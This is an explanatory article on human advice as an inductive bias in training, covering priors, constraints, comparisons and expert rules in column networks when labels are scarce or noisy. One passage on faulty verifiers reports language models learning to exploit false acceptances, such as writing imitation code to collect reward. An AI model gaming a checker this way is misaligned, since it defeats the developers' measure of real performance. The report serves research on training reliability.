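# Human advice during training as an inductive bias when labelled data is scarce or noisy

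## What human advice is and why a learner needs a bias

In machine learning, human advice is information about a task that a person gives a learning system for use in training, other than ordinary labels on single examples. When training a spam filter, for example, a person might label one email as spam, or might give advice that links are irrelevant to whether a message is spam, that a request for money never makes a message less likely to be spam, or that the filter has just sorted a message wrongly. Researchers use advice mostly when labelled examples are scarce or many of the labels are wrong.

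The idea goes back to *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959), which proposed an "advice taker", a program that a person could improve "merely by making statements to it". McCarthy's premise was that a program can learn only the kind of thing that a person could tell it.

### One data set, many generalisations

Suppose a mail filter has only three yes-or-no inputs for each message: whether it contains a link, whether the recipient knows the sender, and whether it mentions money. These give eight kinds of message. A rule for the filter labels each kind "spam" or "not spam", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Now suppose a person labels four messages.

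| Link | Known sender | Mentions money | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | spam |
| yes | yes | yes | spam |
| no | no | no | not spam |
| no | yes | no | not spam |

"Spam if there is a link" fits these labels. So does "spam if it mentions money", because links and money always occur together in the four messages. The labels don't cover four other kinds of message, and a rule can label each of these spam or not spam, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit in total. For each uncovered kind, eight of the 16 rules give "spam" and eight give "not spam", so a vote among them is a tie.

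More labels would help, and in this toy world eight of them would settle everything. Labelling every kind of message quickly becomes impractical, though, because thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion kinds and one unrestricted numerical input allows infinitely many. The learner then needs an inductive bias, which is anything other than the data that makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. This wording is close to Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote that definition in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (1995), but widen the term to include consistency. Mitchell's narrower sense is more useful for asking what advice adds to data.

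Every learning algorithm has some built-in bias. If the filter could use only rules with a single input, two candidates would remain, the link rule and the money rule. A preference for short rules leads to the same two. Neither bias favours one over the other, but a person who knows about email can choose between them. The advice "only the mention of money matters" eliminates fifteen of the sixteen surviving rules, whereas a fifth label would have eliminated eight. It eliminates more because it applies to every kind of message at once, including kinds that nobody has labelled. This also makes false advice harmful. If links are what matters, the advice eliminates the true rule, and the four labels would not reveal the mistake.

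Advice can steer training towards some generalisations without ruling any out, so the data can still favour others. In *Human-Guided Learning of Column Networks*, Das, Yu and colleagues (2019) gave a neural network for classifying linked documents a few preference rules, written in IF-THEN form, that name the label to prefer when their conditions hold. Under one rule, an article that cites another article about obesity is probably about type 2 diabetes.

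### Forms of advice

| Form | What the person gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A label or action to prefer when conditions hold | If a message asks for a password, prefer "spam" |
| Constraint | A limit that the learned model must respect | Adding a request for money never makes a message safer |
| Feature feedback | Marks on the words, variables or image regions that matter | The mention of money matters, the link does not |
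| Comparison | A choice between two outputs or two stretches of behaviour | Route A is better than route B |
| Approval | A verdict on something the learner has just done | "Good" or "bad" after a robot's turn |
| Correction | A better action in place of the one the learner took | "Left, not right", or a hand on the steering wheel |

Researchers use the word "advice" loosely. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) surveyed work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and found "advice" used to mean constraints, explanations, approval and occasionally demonstrations. They define advice as anything a teacher can communicate without performing the task. This excludes demonstrations, in which the teacher performs the task and the agent imitates.

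Forms of advice differ in how much they convey. If a person only judges an action good or bad, a "bad" verdict leaves the agent to find the right action itself, whereas a correction supplies it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally defines a correction as a change that improves on the observed behaviour, so every correction also implies a comparison between the two versions. General rules cover the most, since one rule can apply to cases that have not yet come up, but the person has to foresee those cases. Najar and Chetouani point out that someone who writes rules for a robot must also know what its sensors can detect and what its motors can do.

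At the other end, approval comes close to an ordinary label. A person who says "good" after a robot turns is judging one action in one situation. Unlike an ordinary label, approval is a response to the learner's own behaviour, and it often comes alongside a separate reward that already measures success.

### Two meanings of "during training"

Das and colleagues describe their framework as one in which "a human provides guidance during learning", but the human writes the rules before training starts, and the network applies them again after each pass over the data. This is fixed advice, which is written beforehand and used throughout training. Live advice comes from a person who watches the learner train and reacts to what it does. Both are called guidance "during training", but fixed advice needs an expert for an afternoon, while live advice needs someone at the screen for as long as it continues.

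Najar and Chetouani make nearly the same distinction between general advice, which is self-contained and comes before learning, and contextual advice, which depends on when the teacher gives it. The match is not exact, because a teacher can also comment on recordings of an agent's earlier attempts, and they see no reason why a person could not introduce general rules partway through a task.

People can also prepare guidance before training by turning their knowledge into labels, features, starting weights or demonstrations. Training then runs on data alone. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) lists four places where knowledge can enter: the training data, the set of models under consideration, the learning algorithm, and the final model. According to the paper, practitioners have traditionally used their knowledge to clean the data and design the features,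 where it becomes hard to separate from the rest of the design.

The same advice can be given by any of the three routes. Someone who believes that only money matters can delete the other two columns from the data before training. The filter then can't use links, even if later examples strongly suggest that they matter. Or the designer can add a penalty, at every training step, on any weight the filter gives to links and senders, which enough contrary data will outweigh. Or a person can watch the filter and say so when it starts blocking harmless messages because they contain links. Live advice takes attention, but the person only needs to address mistakes the filter makes. A fair comparison of the routes has to keep the content of the advice the same, because otherwise it measures differences in what the advisers knew.

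### Advice about a target and feedback that sets the target

Advice to the mail filter can be wrong, because whether a message is spam does not depend on what the adviser thinks. Much human feedback in current AI is different. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) distinguish two traditions in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, the environment already supplies a reward, and a person helps the agent earn it sooner, for example by steering it away from a dead end. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to tune chatbots, no reward function is available, so the system estimates one from people's choices between pairs of outputs. They add that a true reward may not even exist where people can judge the output only by subjective criteria such as taste.

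An inductive bias decides between generalisations that fit the data equally well. Choices that define the goal are data, as labels are for the filter, because a generalisation has to fit them. Advice is therefore strictly a bias only when it is about a target that exists independently of the advice. The same remark can play either role. "Route A is better than route B" is advice to a delivery robot if the robot is scored on delivery time, but it is part of the definition of success if the score is whatever the owner happens to like.

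If the learner's target is defined independently of the advice, researchers can train the learner with and without advice and count how many fewer examples the advised learner needs. They can't do this when human comparisons are the system's only source of reward, because removing the comparisons leaves no unadvised learner to use as a baseline.

### Random and systematic noise

Random noise consists of wrong labels scattered without pattern. In the standard model, which Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out, every label flips with the same probability η, below one half, whatever the case. Consider a rule with true error R. It disagrees with a noisy label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, with probability R(1 − η), or because the rule is right and the label wrong, with probability (1 − R)η. Together:

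observed disagreement = η + (1 − 2η) × R

Because the right-hand side rises with R, the rule with the lowest true error is also, in expectation, the rule that disagrees least with the noisy labels. Noise multiplies the gaps between rules by 1 − 2η, which narrows them but keeps the rules in the same order. A large enough sample is still sufficient to detect the gaps, but narrower gaps require more data. The sample size in the guarantee that Diochnos presents grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², taking η as the highest flip rate the learner has to allow for, so going from 25% to 40% wrong labels multiplies it by 6.25.

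Systematic noise follows a pattern, and the arithmetic changes. Suppose that spam is exactly the mail that mentions money, that the eight kinds of message are equally common, and that one labeller always passes messages from known senders. That labeller gets two kinds of the eight wrong, which makes 25% of the labels. Compare the true rule with a rule that copies the labeller's habit:

| Rule | True error | Disagreement with labels, 25% random noise | Disagreement with labels, labeller trusts known senders |
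|---|---|---|---|
| Spam if it mentions money | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Spam if it mentions money and the sender is unknown | 25% | 37.5% | 0% |

Both columns have the same share of wrong labels, but a different rule wins in each. More data favours the true rule when the noise is random, but makes the wrong rule look more certain when the labeller is biased.

Patterned noise does not always do permanent damage. Diochnos also describes noise whose rate varies from case to case, as it would if experts found some cases harder than others, but stays below one half, so the right label is still the more likely one in every case. The damage is permanent where the pattern makes a wrong label more likely than the right one. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower bound on it. If the labels carry too little signal in a share ε of cases, then in the worst case every learning method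 has an excess error of at least a fixed ε(K − 1)/K for K classes (ε/2 for two), plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) likewise derives an "irreducible" error that rises in proportion to the noise rate.

These limits hold for learners that have only the noisy labels and no further assumptions, and advice adds an assumption. The rule "Knowing the sender does not make a message safe" provides information that the biased labels lack, however many there are. Advice can also be wrong. A wrong rule errs wherever its conditions hold, so it adds a second source of systematic noise. If the person who wrote the rules also trained the labellers, the rules and the labels may be wrong about the same cases.

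When a learner produces its own answers, the effect of faulty feedback depends on the kind of error. Developers now train language models with a verifier, a program that checks each answer and gives a reward if it passes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty verifiers. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final score. Always rejecting correct answers in one common format also only slowed training, because the models learned to avoid that format. Verifiers that accepted any answer containing a certain word did lasting harm. When the word was "Certainly", performance levelled off below that of models trained without verifier errors. When it was "python", performance collapsed to near zero because the models learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number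 as its output.

So a learner can work around a systematic error that withholds reward, but it can learn to exploit one that gives reward wrongly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls a false acceptance exploitable when the model can produce the behaviour that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that behaviour. It also finds that random errors shrink the training signal, multiplying it by one minus the sum of the wrong-acceptance and wrong-rejection rates. This factor is again 1 − 2η when both rates equal η.

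### The same accuracy sooner, or a better one

Advice can help a learner reach the same accuracy sooner, or reach a higher accuracy than it ever would without advice. "Sooner" can mean with fewer labelled examples (sample efficiency) or with fewer passes over the same examples, which saves computing time but not labels. Das and colleagues report both faster learning and higher final accuracy. On medical abstracts and tweets about disasters, their network matched the final accuracy of an identical network without advice, but took fewer passes to get there. On corporate messages and posts from online debates, it learned faster and also reached a higher final accuracy.

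More data overcomes scarcity and random noise, so in those cases advice should mostly save time or labels. When labels are systematically wrong, more of the same data doesn't correct the errors, but advice can improve the best performance the learner can reach.

Final accuracy is always measured after training on some amount of data, so a higher final accuracy is easy to confuse with a saving in labels. On the corporate messages, Das and colleagues saw the advised network reach a higher final accuracy when they trained on 24% of the data. When they varied the sample size, the advised network led on small samples by a measure that pools all the classes, but the lead faded as the sample grew. By that measure, the advice reduced the number of labels needed rather than raising the accuracy the network could eventually reach.

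## When advice saves labelled examples: the theory

The number of labels that advice can save is easiest to calculate when the advice is a guess at a single number. Suppose a clinic predicts blood pressure with a linear regression, which multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a coefficient and adds up the results. A doctor may have a good idea of one coefficient before the clinic collects any data. In Bayesian statistics, this belief is called a prior. Here it is a bell curve centred on the doctor's guess, with a variance τ² that is small if the doctor is confident.

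### A prior on one coefficient

Call the true coefficient β and the error in the doctor's guess δ. Blood pressure also varies for reasons outside the regression, with variance σ². Assume that the measurements are uncorrelated and scaled to an average square of one. In this "orthogonal" case the clinic can estimate each coefficient separately, and n patients give an estimate that is right on average and has variance σ²/n. Bayes' rule then takes a weighted average:

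estimate = w × doctor's guess + (1 − w) × estimate from data, where w = σ²/(σ² + nτ²)

The weight w on the guess shrinks as patients accumulate. The expected squared error is the squared bias that comes from the doctor's mistake, plus what remains of the variance:

error with the prior = w²δ² + (1 − w)²σ²/n

Without a prior the error is σ²/n. The prior therefore helps if the bias it adds is no larger than the variance it removes, which means w²δ² ≤ w(2 − w)σ²/n. Dividing by w² and substituting for w gives a simple condition:

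δ² ≤ 2τ² + σ²/n

If δ² ≤ 2τ², the condition holds at every sample size. Otherwise it holds only up to a crossover at n* = σ²/(δ² − 2τ²) patients, beyond which the clinic would do better to ignore the doctor. The table gives the expected squared error for σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.1.

| Patients | No prior | Guess off by 0.4 | Guess off by 0.5 | Guess off by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.140 | 0.215 | 0.835 |
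| 5 | 0.200 | 0.093 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.133 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 | 0.0103 | 0.0165 |

A guess that is off by 0.4 helps with any number of patients, one that is off by 0.5 helps with up to 20, and one that is off by 1 helps only with a single patient. The first guess saves roughly the same number of labels however many patients there are. With five patients, it gives the accuracy that would otherwise take about 11, saving about six labels. With 100 patients, it saves about four, which hardly matters.

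The harm from a bad guess depends on the doctor's confidence as well as the size of the mistake. If the doctor who is off by 1 is less confident, so that τ² = 0.5, the advice helps at every sample size, though with five patients it cuts the error only from 0.200 to 0.184. If doctors are on average exactly as accurate as they claim, so that δ² averages τ², their advice helps as much as σ²/τ² extra patients would at every sample size, or ten patients when τ² = 0.1.

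### Shrinkage as a harder rival

So far we have compared the doctor's guess with using no prior at all, which is a weak baseline. Statisticians with little data routinely use shrinkage, which pulls every coefficient towards zero and needs no expert. In the formula, shrinkage is a prior with a guess of zero and an error equal to β. If both priors have the same variance, they leave the same variance in the estimate, so the doctor's guess gives a better estimate than shrinkage only if it is closer to the truth than zero is.

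Suppose the true coefficient is 0.3 and the doctor guesses 0.8. With five patients, the expected error is 0.200 without a prior, 0.133 with the doctor's advice and 0.062 with shrinkage. The doctor's advice saves labels compared with no prior, but gives a larger expected error than shrinkage at every sample size.

The clinic can also estimate τ² from the data, which limits the damage from an overconfident adviser. But Zou and Liu (2026), who restate the crossover in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* for an audit of priors supplied by language models, point out that even then the guarantee against harm holds only relative to using no prior. An experiment that compares a model given advice with one given neither advice nor shrinkage will therefore overstate the value of the advice.

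### Advice in a neural network's training objective

Nobody has opinions about the individual weights of a neural network, so advice to a network usually concerns its outputs. Yang and Ren (2022), in *Informed Learning by Wide Neural Networks*, analysed the case in which an expert supplies a formula, rule or older model that gives an answer, or limits on the answer, for any input. The network trains on labelled examples, some of which may be wrong, and on unlabelled inputs where only the advice applies. It minimises

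(1 − α) × average loss against the labels + α × average loss against the advice

Here α is the advice weight, the share of each training update that comes from the advice.

Yang and Ren show that a network trained in this way learns a compromise between labels and advice where the two cover nearly the same inputs. There the advice acts as a regulariser, which can stop the network from fitting errors in the labels. In regions without labels, the network follows the advice, which replaces the missing labels.

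Their theory has a measure of quality for each role. "Knowledge imperfectness", Q_K, is the error, measured against the true answers, of a model that follows the advice as closely as possible. "Knowledge-regularized label imperfectness", Q_R, is the same error for a model that best fits a mixture of the labels and the advice near the labelled inputs. If the mixture contains no advice, Q_R measures the quality of the labels alone.

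The generalisation theorem bounds the trained network's true error, with high probability, by

(1 − α)Q_R + αQ_K + C × [(1 − α)/√(number of labels) + α/√(number of unlabelled inputs)]

plus a small term for imperfect optimisation. C depends on the network and on the confidence required. More data shrinks only the part in square brackets. Raising α makes the bound depend less on scarce labels and more on unlabelled inputs, which are usually cheap, but adds more of the error in the advice.

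A single weight controls both roles of advice, though an expert's rule might correct labels well but replace them poorly. Yang and Ren therefore propose a second weight for advice near labelled inputs. The designer can tune this second weight to minimise Q_R before setting α.

From a looser version of the bound they work out how many labels the network needs to reach a target error e:

- If Q_K is no larger than e, the network needs no labels, only enough unlabelled inputs on which to apply the advice.
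- If Q_K is larger than e but the labels are good enough, they set α = e/Q_K. The number of labels then falls to a fraction (1 − e/Q_K)² of the number needed without advice. With a target of 0.1, advice with an error of 0.2 cuts the labels to a quarter, and advice with an error of 0.4 cuts them to 56%.
- If e/Q_K + e/Q_R is below 1, the bound guarantees nothing near the target, however much data there is.

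These fractions are rough because the calculation keeps (1 − α)Q_R and αQ_K each below e, so their sum can approach 2e. A weighted average of Q_R and Q_K can't be lower than both. If the advised network is more accurate than both its labels and its adviser, the improvement has to come from Q_R, where the labels and the advice correct each other at the same inputs.

The theorem also assumes a network far larger than any in use. The required number of neurons per layer grows as (1/φ)¹¹ᵇ⁺⁴, where b is the number of inputs and φ is the size of the regions within which the network treats inputs alike. With one input and φ = 0.1, that factor alone is 10¹⁵. Yang and Ren acknowledge that much smaller networks work in practice. They also assume that both losses are bounded and, as functions of the network's output, strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped).

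The theory was tested by training a network to learn a rippled, bowl-shaped function. The advice was a lower and an upper limit on the output at each input. This advice reduced the test error, most of all when labels were few and noisy. With 400 labels and a well-chosen second weight, the network did almost as well with noisy labels as with clean ones. However, the label noise was random. The limits were imprecise but always contained the true value, so this experiment can't show what happens when the expert is wrong.

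### Constraints that rule out models

Advice can also limit which models the learner may choose. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) studied advice about how a model should reach its answers. For instance, a doctor might require that coloured patches beside a skin lesion in a photograph have no effect on the diagnosis. The learner can check this using the model's gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.

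In their set-up, a person provides constraints of this kind on k examples, which need no labels. The learner then looks for the model that makes the fewest mistakes on n labelled examples while breaking the constraints by at most s on average over the k examples. The slack s allows for advice that even the best model would not follow exactly.

For ordinary supervised learning, a standard bound on the true error is the error of the best model in the set of candidates, plus a penalty for the size of the set. The penalty uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the candidates can fit random labels on n examples. A large, flexible set can fit almost anything, so a good fit to a few labels is weak evidence. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound with the same structure for a set that the advice has narrowed:

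true error ≤ best error among models within s − ε_k + 2 × complexity of the set within s + ε_k + a term that shrinks as 1/√n

As with the doctor, advice reduces variance but may add bias. It lowers the bound's complexity term but may exclude the best model and so raise the first term. The bound is only an upper limit, so a lower value does not prove that the advised model is more accurate.

The quantity ε_k appears because advice given on examples has to generalise too. A model can satisfy the doctor's constraints on 20 photographs and violate them on the next. With 95% confidence and a measure of violation between 0 and 1, one part of ε_k is √(ln 80/(2k)), which is 0.33 for k = 20 examples, 0.12 for 150 and 0.05 for 1,000. A second part grows with the variety of ways candidate models can violate the constraints. If the constraints are arbitrary, with no connection between one example and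 the next, satisfying them on a sample is no evidence that a model will satisfy them on new cases.

For linear models, the gain can be calculated. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the advice fixes the direction of the model's coefficients to within 0.1 radians, about six degrees. In 1,000 dimensions, this cuts the bound on complexity to about a tenth. Because the bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, a hundredth of the labels then gives the same bound as training without advice. In ten dimensions, the bound falls only to 40%, so about a sixth of the labels are needed. Advice this precise is demanding to give, because anyone who knows the direction to within six degrees already knows most of the answer.

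The result for networks with one hidden layer requires more of the advice, which has to specify the gradient almost everywhere, to within a tolerance. The bound beats the standard one only if the tolerance is less than two thirds of the average weight that the network may give each hidden neuron. A wider network therefore needs more precise advice, unless the overall limit on the weights is also larger.

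The experiments also moved from perfect to imperfect advice. In a linear regression with exact gradients on 20 examples, both methods that used the advice did much better than those that did not. But the gradient of a linear model is its slope, so only the intercept was left to learn. For YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, the advice came from a labelling function, a hand-written rule that votes for a label or abstains. For example, a rule might vote "positive" when a review contains "delicious". Pukdee and colleagues used the rule's approximate gradients on 150 examples, and across 40 runs their method was the most accurate at most of the label counts they tried.

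Their method also uses unlabelled data, so part of its lead over ordinary training may not come from the advice. The more informative comparison is with self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled examples. Their method beat self-training in most of the text experiments. On synthetic data for a small neural network, it led when labels were few, but self-training without advice caught up once there were enough labels.

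### Comparisons in place of labels

An adviser who can't state a rule or explain an answer may still be able to compare two examples. People often find it easier to say which of two messages looks more like spam than to label either one. These comparisons help the learner find the right labels with fewer questions, whereas in chatbot training they define the target itself.

Suppose a learner has a million unlabelled messages and can choose which ones to ask about. If a single score decides what is spam, the learner can sort the messages by score and find the cut-off by repeated halving, which takes about 22 labels. This advantage can disappear when each message has two measurements and the boundary is a straight line. If the messages lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, and the learner can't rule out all such lines without asking about every message.

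Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, showed that comparisons remove this obstacle in two dimensions. The learner can now also ask which of two messages lies closer to the boundary. It proceeds in rounds:

1. Pick 30 unlabelled messages at random and ask for their labels.
2. Use at most 30 comparisons to find the spam message closest to the boundary, q, and the closest message that is not spam.
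3. Draw the smallest convex shape around the spam messages, and take the two corners next to q, called p and r. Label as spam every message in the wedge that opens from q through p and r. Do the same on the other side of the boundary.
4. Repeat with the messages that still have no label.

The third step is safe because p and r are both farther from the boundary than q. Moving from q towards either of them leads away from the boundary, and so does any combination of the two moves, so every point in the wedge is on the spam side. Each round has at least a 50% chance of labelling at least half of the remaining messages. Labelling a million messages therefore takes about 40 rounds on average, or 2,400 questions.

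The saving does not automatically carry over to data with three or more dimensions. There, some arrangements of points have several possible boundaries that label the points differently but put them in the same order of distance. Comparisons can't distinguish these boundaries, so the number of questions again grows in proportion to the number of points. Kane and colleagues recover the logarithmic saving if either each point can be described in a limited number of bits or no point lies very close to the boundary relative to the spread of the data. Even with a wide gap around the boundary, the number of questions must still grow with the number of dimensions in the worst case.

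They also assume that every answer is correct. The learner treats each answer as a logical fact, so a single mistake can mislabel a whole wedge. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) adapts the method to answers that are right with probability at least ½ + λ. Its learner uses extra comparisons to identify reliable answers, and may abstain on a small share of cases. The number of questions still grows only logarithmically as the target error falls, but the bound contains a factor of 1/λ¹⁰. Raising the share of wrong answers from 10% to 30% multiplies that factor by about a thousand.

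People are more likely to make mistakes on close calls, so Hopkins and colleagues also considered answers whose accuracy falls toward chance near the boundary. They proved that in this case the number of questions must grow as a power of one over the target error, so comparisons no longer provide the logarithmic saving and mainly make the learner more reliable.

*Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a learner that sorts examples using comparisons, then uses a few labels to find where in the sorted list the positive examples begin. The number of labels it needs does not depend on how complicated the boundary between positive and negative examples is. This is valuable when an expert can compare two patients at a glance but labelling one requires surgery. The total number of questions may not fall much, because comparisons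 replace the labels.

Their method tolerates mistakes in any pattern if they are rare. It can reach an error of e only if the share of pairs in which the expert ranks a negative example above a positive one is of order e². A small but consistent error in comparisons can become a much larger error in classification. Suppose an expert mistakenly ranks one tenth of the patients, all healthy, as sicker than another tenth who are ill. This reverses only the pairs with one patient from each group, or 2% of all pairs, yet the learner misclassifies at least 10% of the patients wherever it puts the cut-off.

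### Ranking and selection

A question about several examples at once can convey more still. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, compared three kinds of question for learning to classify words as positive or negative:

| Question about four words | Possible answers | Maximum information | Questions to reach 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 2 | 1 bit | about 1,300 |
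| Pick the most positive or most negative word and label it | 8 | 3 bits | about 500 |
| Rank all four and mark where the positive words end | 120 | 6.9 bits | 196 |

The learner started from an existing numerical representation of each word, in which sentiment scores rise roughly in line with distance from the boundary. It assumed that the probability of a person choosing a word rises exponentially with this distance, and treated a ranking as a series of such choices. After each answer, it updated its belief about the boundary by Bayes' rule, then asked about the words on which its candidate boundaries disagreed most. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues prove that the minimum number of questions is proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the maximum information per question. That maximum is 6.9 times higher for ranking than for labelling, close to the measured saving of a factor of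 6.6.

The 85% cut in questions overstates the saving in work, because each ranking also labels four words. The 196 rankings involve 784 word labels, about 40% fewer than labelling alone. Crowdworkers' response times give a similar saving. A label took about 4.4 seconds and a ranking of four words about 17.3, for totals of roughly 95 minutes for labels and 57 for rankings. Picking a single word took 6.5 seconds, or 54 minutes in total, about the same as ranking, although it needed more than twice as many questions. The researchers found that ranking ten words at a time gave the most information per second with their interface, and estimated that choosing questions in this way cuts the time by more than 57%.

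The response times came from people, but the answers came from programs that simulated human advisers. For each word, the programs drew a score at random around a published average, then used the scores to answer. The same averages defined the right answers, so the programs' errors were random rather than systematic. The researchers assume that answers are independent of each other once the boundary is known, but acknowledge that fatigue and context could break this assumption.

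### Errors shared by advice and labels

These results concern the number of examples, and none shows that advice shortens training. Yang and Ren prove that a network reaches a compromise between labels and advice, but not that it does so in fewer steps than a network trained without advice. The theorems also do not cover advisers who adjust their advice as they see the learner improve.

A more serious gap is that the crossover formula ignores whether the adviser and the data are wrong in the same direction. In the doctor example, with σ² = 1, τ² = 0.1 and 20 patients, the clinic's records might be skewed so that the data alone put the coefficient 0.3 too high on average. The expected squared error without advice would then be 0.140. A doctor whose guess is 0.5 too low reduces it to 0.023, because the two mistakes partly cancel, whereas a doctor whose guess is 0.5 too high raises it to 0.157.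 The formula predicts that both doctors would break even, because it depends only on the square of δ.

Checking the advice against the data would lead the clinic to trust the wrong doctor, because the harmful guess differs from the estimate from the data by only 0.2 on average, and the helpful one by 0.8. Zou and Liu warn that their own safeguards have the same problem, since they accept a biased prior if the data have the same bias.

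Yang and Ren's Q_R includes the effect of shared mistakes, but computing it requires the true answers, which the clinic lacks. Pukdee and colleagues measure error against the same source that supplies the training labels, so in their theorem a consistently wrong label counts as correct. Hopkins and colleagues require every answer to be more likely right than wrong, which excludes an expert who usually gets one kind of case wrong.

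The theorem of Xu and colleagues comes closest, since it allows mistakes in any pattern, including ones that labels and comparisons share, but only at very low rates. For a classifier with 5% error, only on the order of 0.25% of pairs can be reversed, and a single shared misconception could easily reverse far more.

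## Expert rules applied at every training step

In their experiments, Das and colleagues apply the fixed advice through the Knowledge-augmented Column Network, which they built for data with too few labels or systematically wrong ones. The network includes a formula for resolving conflicts between a rule and a label.

### Column networks

Pham, Tran and colleagues (2016), in *Column Networks for Collective Classification*, designed the underlying network for records with links between them, such as papers that cite one another or films that share an actor. Each record has its own column, which is a small neural network with several layers. At each layer, the column combines its own output from the layer below with the average output of its neighbours' columns:

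new output = g(b + W × own previous output + (1/z) × sum over link types of V × neighbours' average previous output)

W, V and b are weights that the network learns, g is a simple non-linear function, and z is a constant that stops the sum from growing too large. After one layer, a column has information from the records next to it, and after ten layers, from records up to ten links away. The last layer converts the column's output into a probability for each label. All columns and layers share the same weights, so a deeper network has no more weights to learn.

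One test of the column network used PubMed abstracts about diabetes, which the network had to sort into three classes. The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of records given a label that belong to that class) with recall (the share of records in a class that receive its label). Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all classes. The column network scored 89.8, and a similar network that ignored the citations scored 87.9. Using citations therefore added about two points with that amount of training data, which suggests that a rule about citations has little room to improve the result unless labels are scarcer.

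### From a rule to a gate

Suppose the task is to find papers about carcinoid metastasis, the spread of a kind of tumour. Some AI papers mention the disease only because they test an algorithm on medical data. Das and colleagues give this rule as an example:

IF paper A contains the word "AI", paper B contains the word "domain", and B cites A, THEN prefer the label "irrelevant" for B.

A and B stand for any two papers, so the rule covers every pair that fits. Before training, the program searches the whole network of records for matches and stores them in masks, which are tables of zeros and ones. One mask marks the records and features that a rule affects, another marks the affected links, and a third gives the preferred label for each record. If several rules cover a record, the program uses the label that most of them prefer, or the label in the data if there is a tie. The mask for links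 needs a cell for every ordered pair of records, or about 389 million cells for the 19,717 PubMed abstracts.

During training, the program measures how far the network is from following each rule. The network gives every label a score Ψ and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(label) = e^Ψ(label) / sum of e^Ψ over all labels

Das and colleagues treat following the advice as maximising the logarithm of the preferred label's probability. The derivative of that logarithm with respect to any label's score is I − P, where I is 1 for the preferred label and 0 for the rest, and P is the probability the network gives that label. They call this derivative the advice gradient. If the rule prefers "irrelevant" and the network gives it a probability of 30%, the advice gradient for that label is 0.7. At 95% it is only 0.05, so the advice has less effect as the preferred label's probability rises.

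The advice gradient then sets a gate:

gate = exp(α × advice gradient)

When a rule covers a record, the gate multiplies the inputs to each layer of that record's column, both from the record itself and from its neighbours. With an advice gradient of 0.7, the gate is about 2.0 if the advice weight α is 1, and 1.15 if α is 0.2. Records that no rule covers have a gate of 1, which leaves their inputs unchanged. The program recalculates the gates after each pass, so the rules stay fixed but their strength varies between records and between passes.

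### When a rule contradicts a label

Das and colleagues also derive a combined gradient, following earlier work by Odom and colleagues (2015) on probabilistic logic:

(1 − α) × (label − P) + α × (rule − P)

Take a record that belongs to class 1 but has the wrong label, 0. A rule correctly prefers class 1, and the network currently gives class 1 a probability P. The data part of the gradient is −P and the advice part is 1 − P, so the total is

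(1 − α)(−P) + α(1 − P) = α − P

Training raises P when it is below α and lowers it when it is above α, so P settles at α. With α = 0.3, the network gives the right class a probability of 30% and still predicts the wrong one. Its prediction follows the rule instead of the label only when α exceeds 0.5.

If the rule and the label agree, the combined gradient is 1 − P for any α, so correct rules add nothing to this objective on correctly labelled records. The formula also gives the same result as replacing the label 0 with a fractional label of α before training. Das and colleagues nevertheless present their framework as more general than guidance from pre-processing, but they did not test this claim.

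Labels are rarely wrong one at a time when the noise is systematic. Suppose that a rule covers a group of records that the network cannot tell apart, that all of them belong to class 1, and that a share m have the wrong label. A correct rule makes P settle at 1 − m(1 − α), and a wrong rule makes it settle at (1 − α)(1 − m). The network predicts the right class if the result is above one half, which gives these limits on the share of wrong labels:

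| Advice weight α | Right class wins with a correct rule if wrong labels are below | Right class wins with a wrong rule if wrong labels are below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no advice) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | 83% | 17% |
| Above 0.5 | Any share | Never |

A moderate weight on the rule can therefore correct for a labeller who usually gets one kind of case wrong, and it still lets the model learn the right answer from mostly correct labels when the rule is wrong. Correcting for a labeller who always gets that kind of case wrong takes a weight above 0.5, but then a wrong rule overrides even perfect labels.

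### Gates and the loss

These limits follow from the combined gradient, but the program that Das and colleagues describe applies the advice through the gates instead. A gate changes the strength of a record's inputs but not their direction. If the words in a paper push the network towards "relevant", a gate of 2 doubles that push, even if the rule favours "irrelevant". Training can later adjust the weights, but only to reduce the loss, which is its measure of error. Unless the loss includes the advice, training fits only the label, so gates alone would not make P settle at α.

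The published descriptions of the loss contradict each other. The derivation adds an advice term to the loss. The description of the algorithm has no such term, but multiplies the original loss by 1 − α and uses α to compute the gates. According to the experimental section, the gates "do not alter the loss". A shorter workshop paper by Das, Dhami and colleagues (2019), *Knowledge-augmented Column Networks*, repeats both the combined gradient and the statement about the gates.

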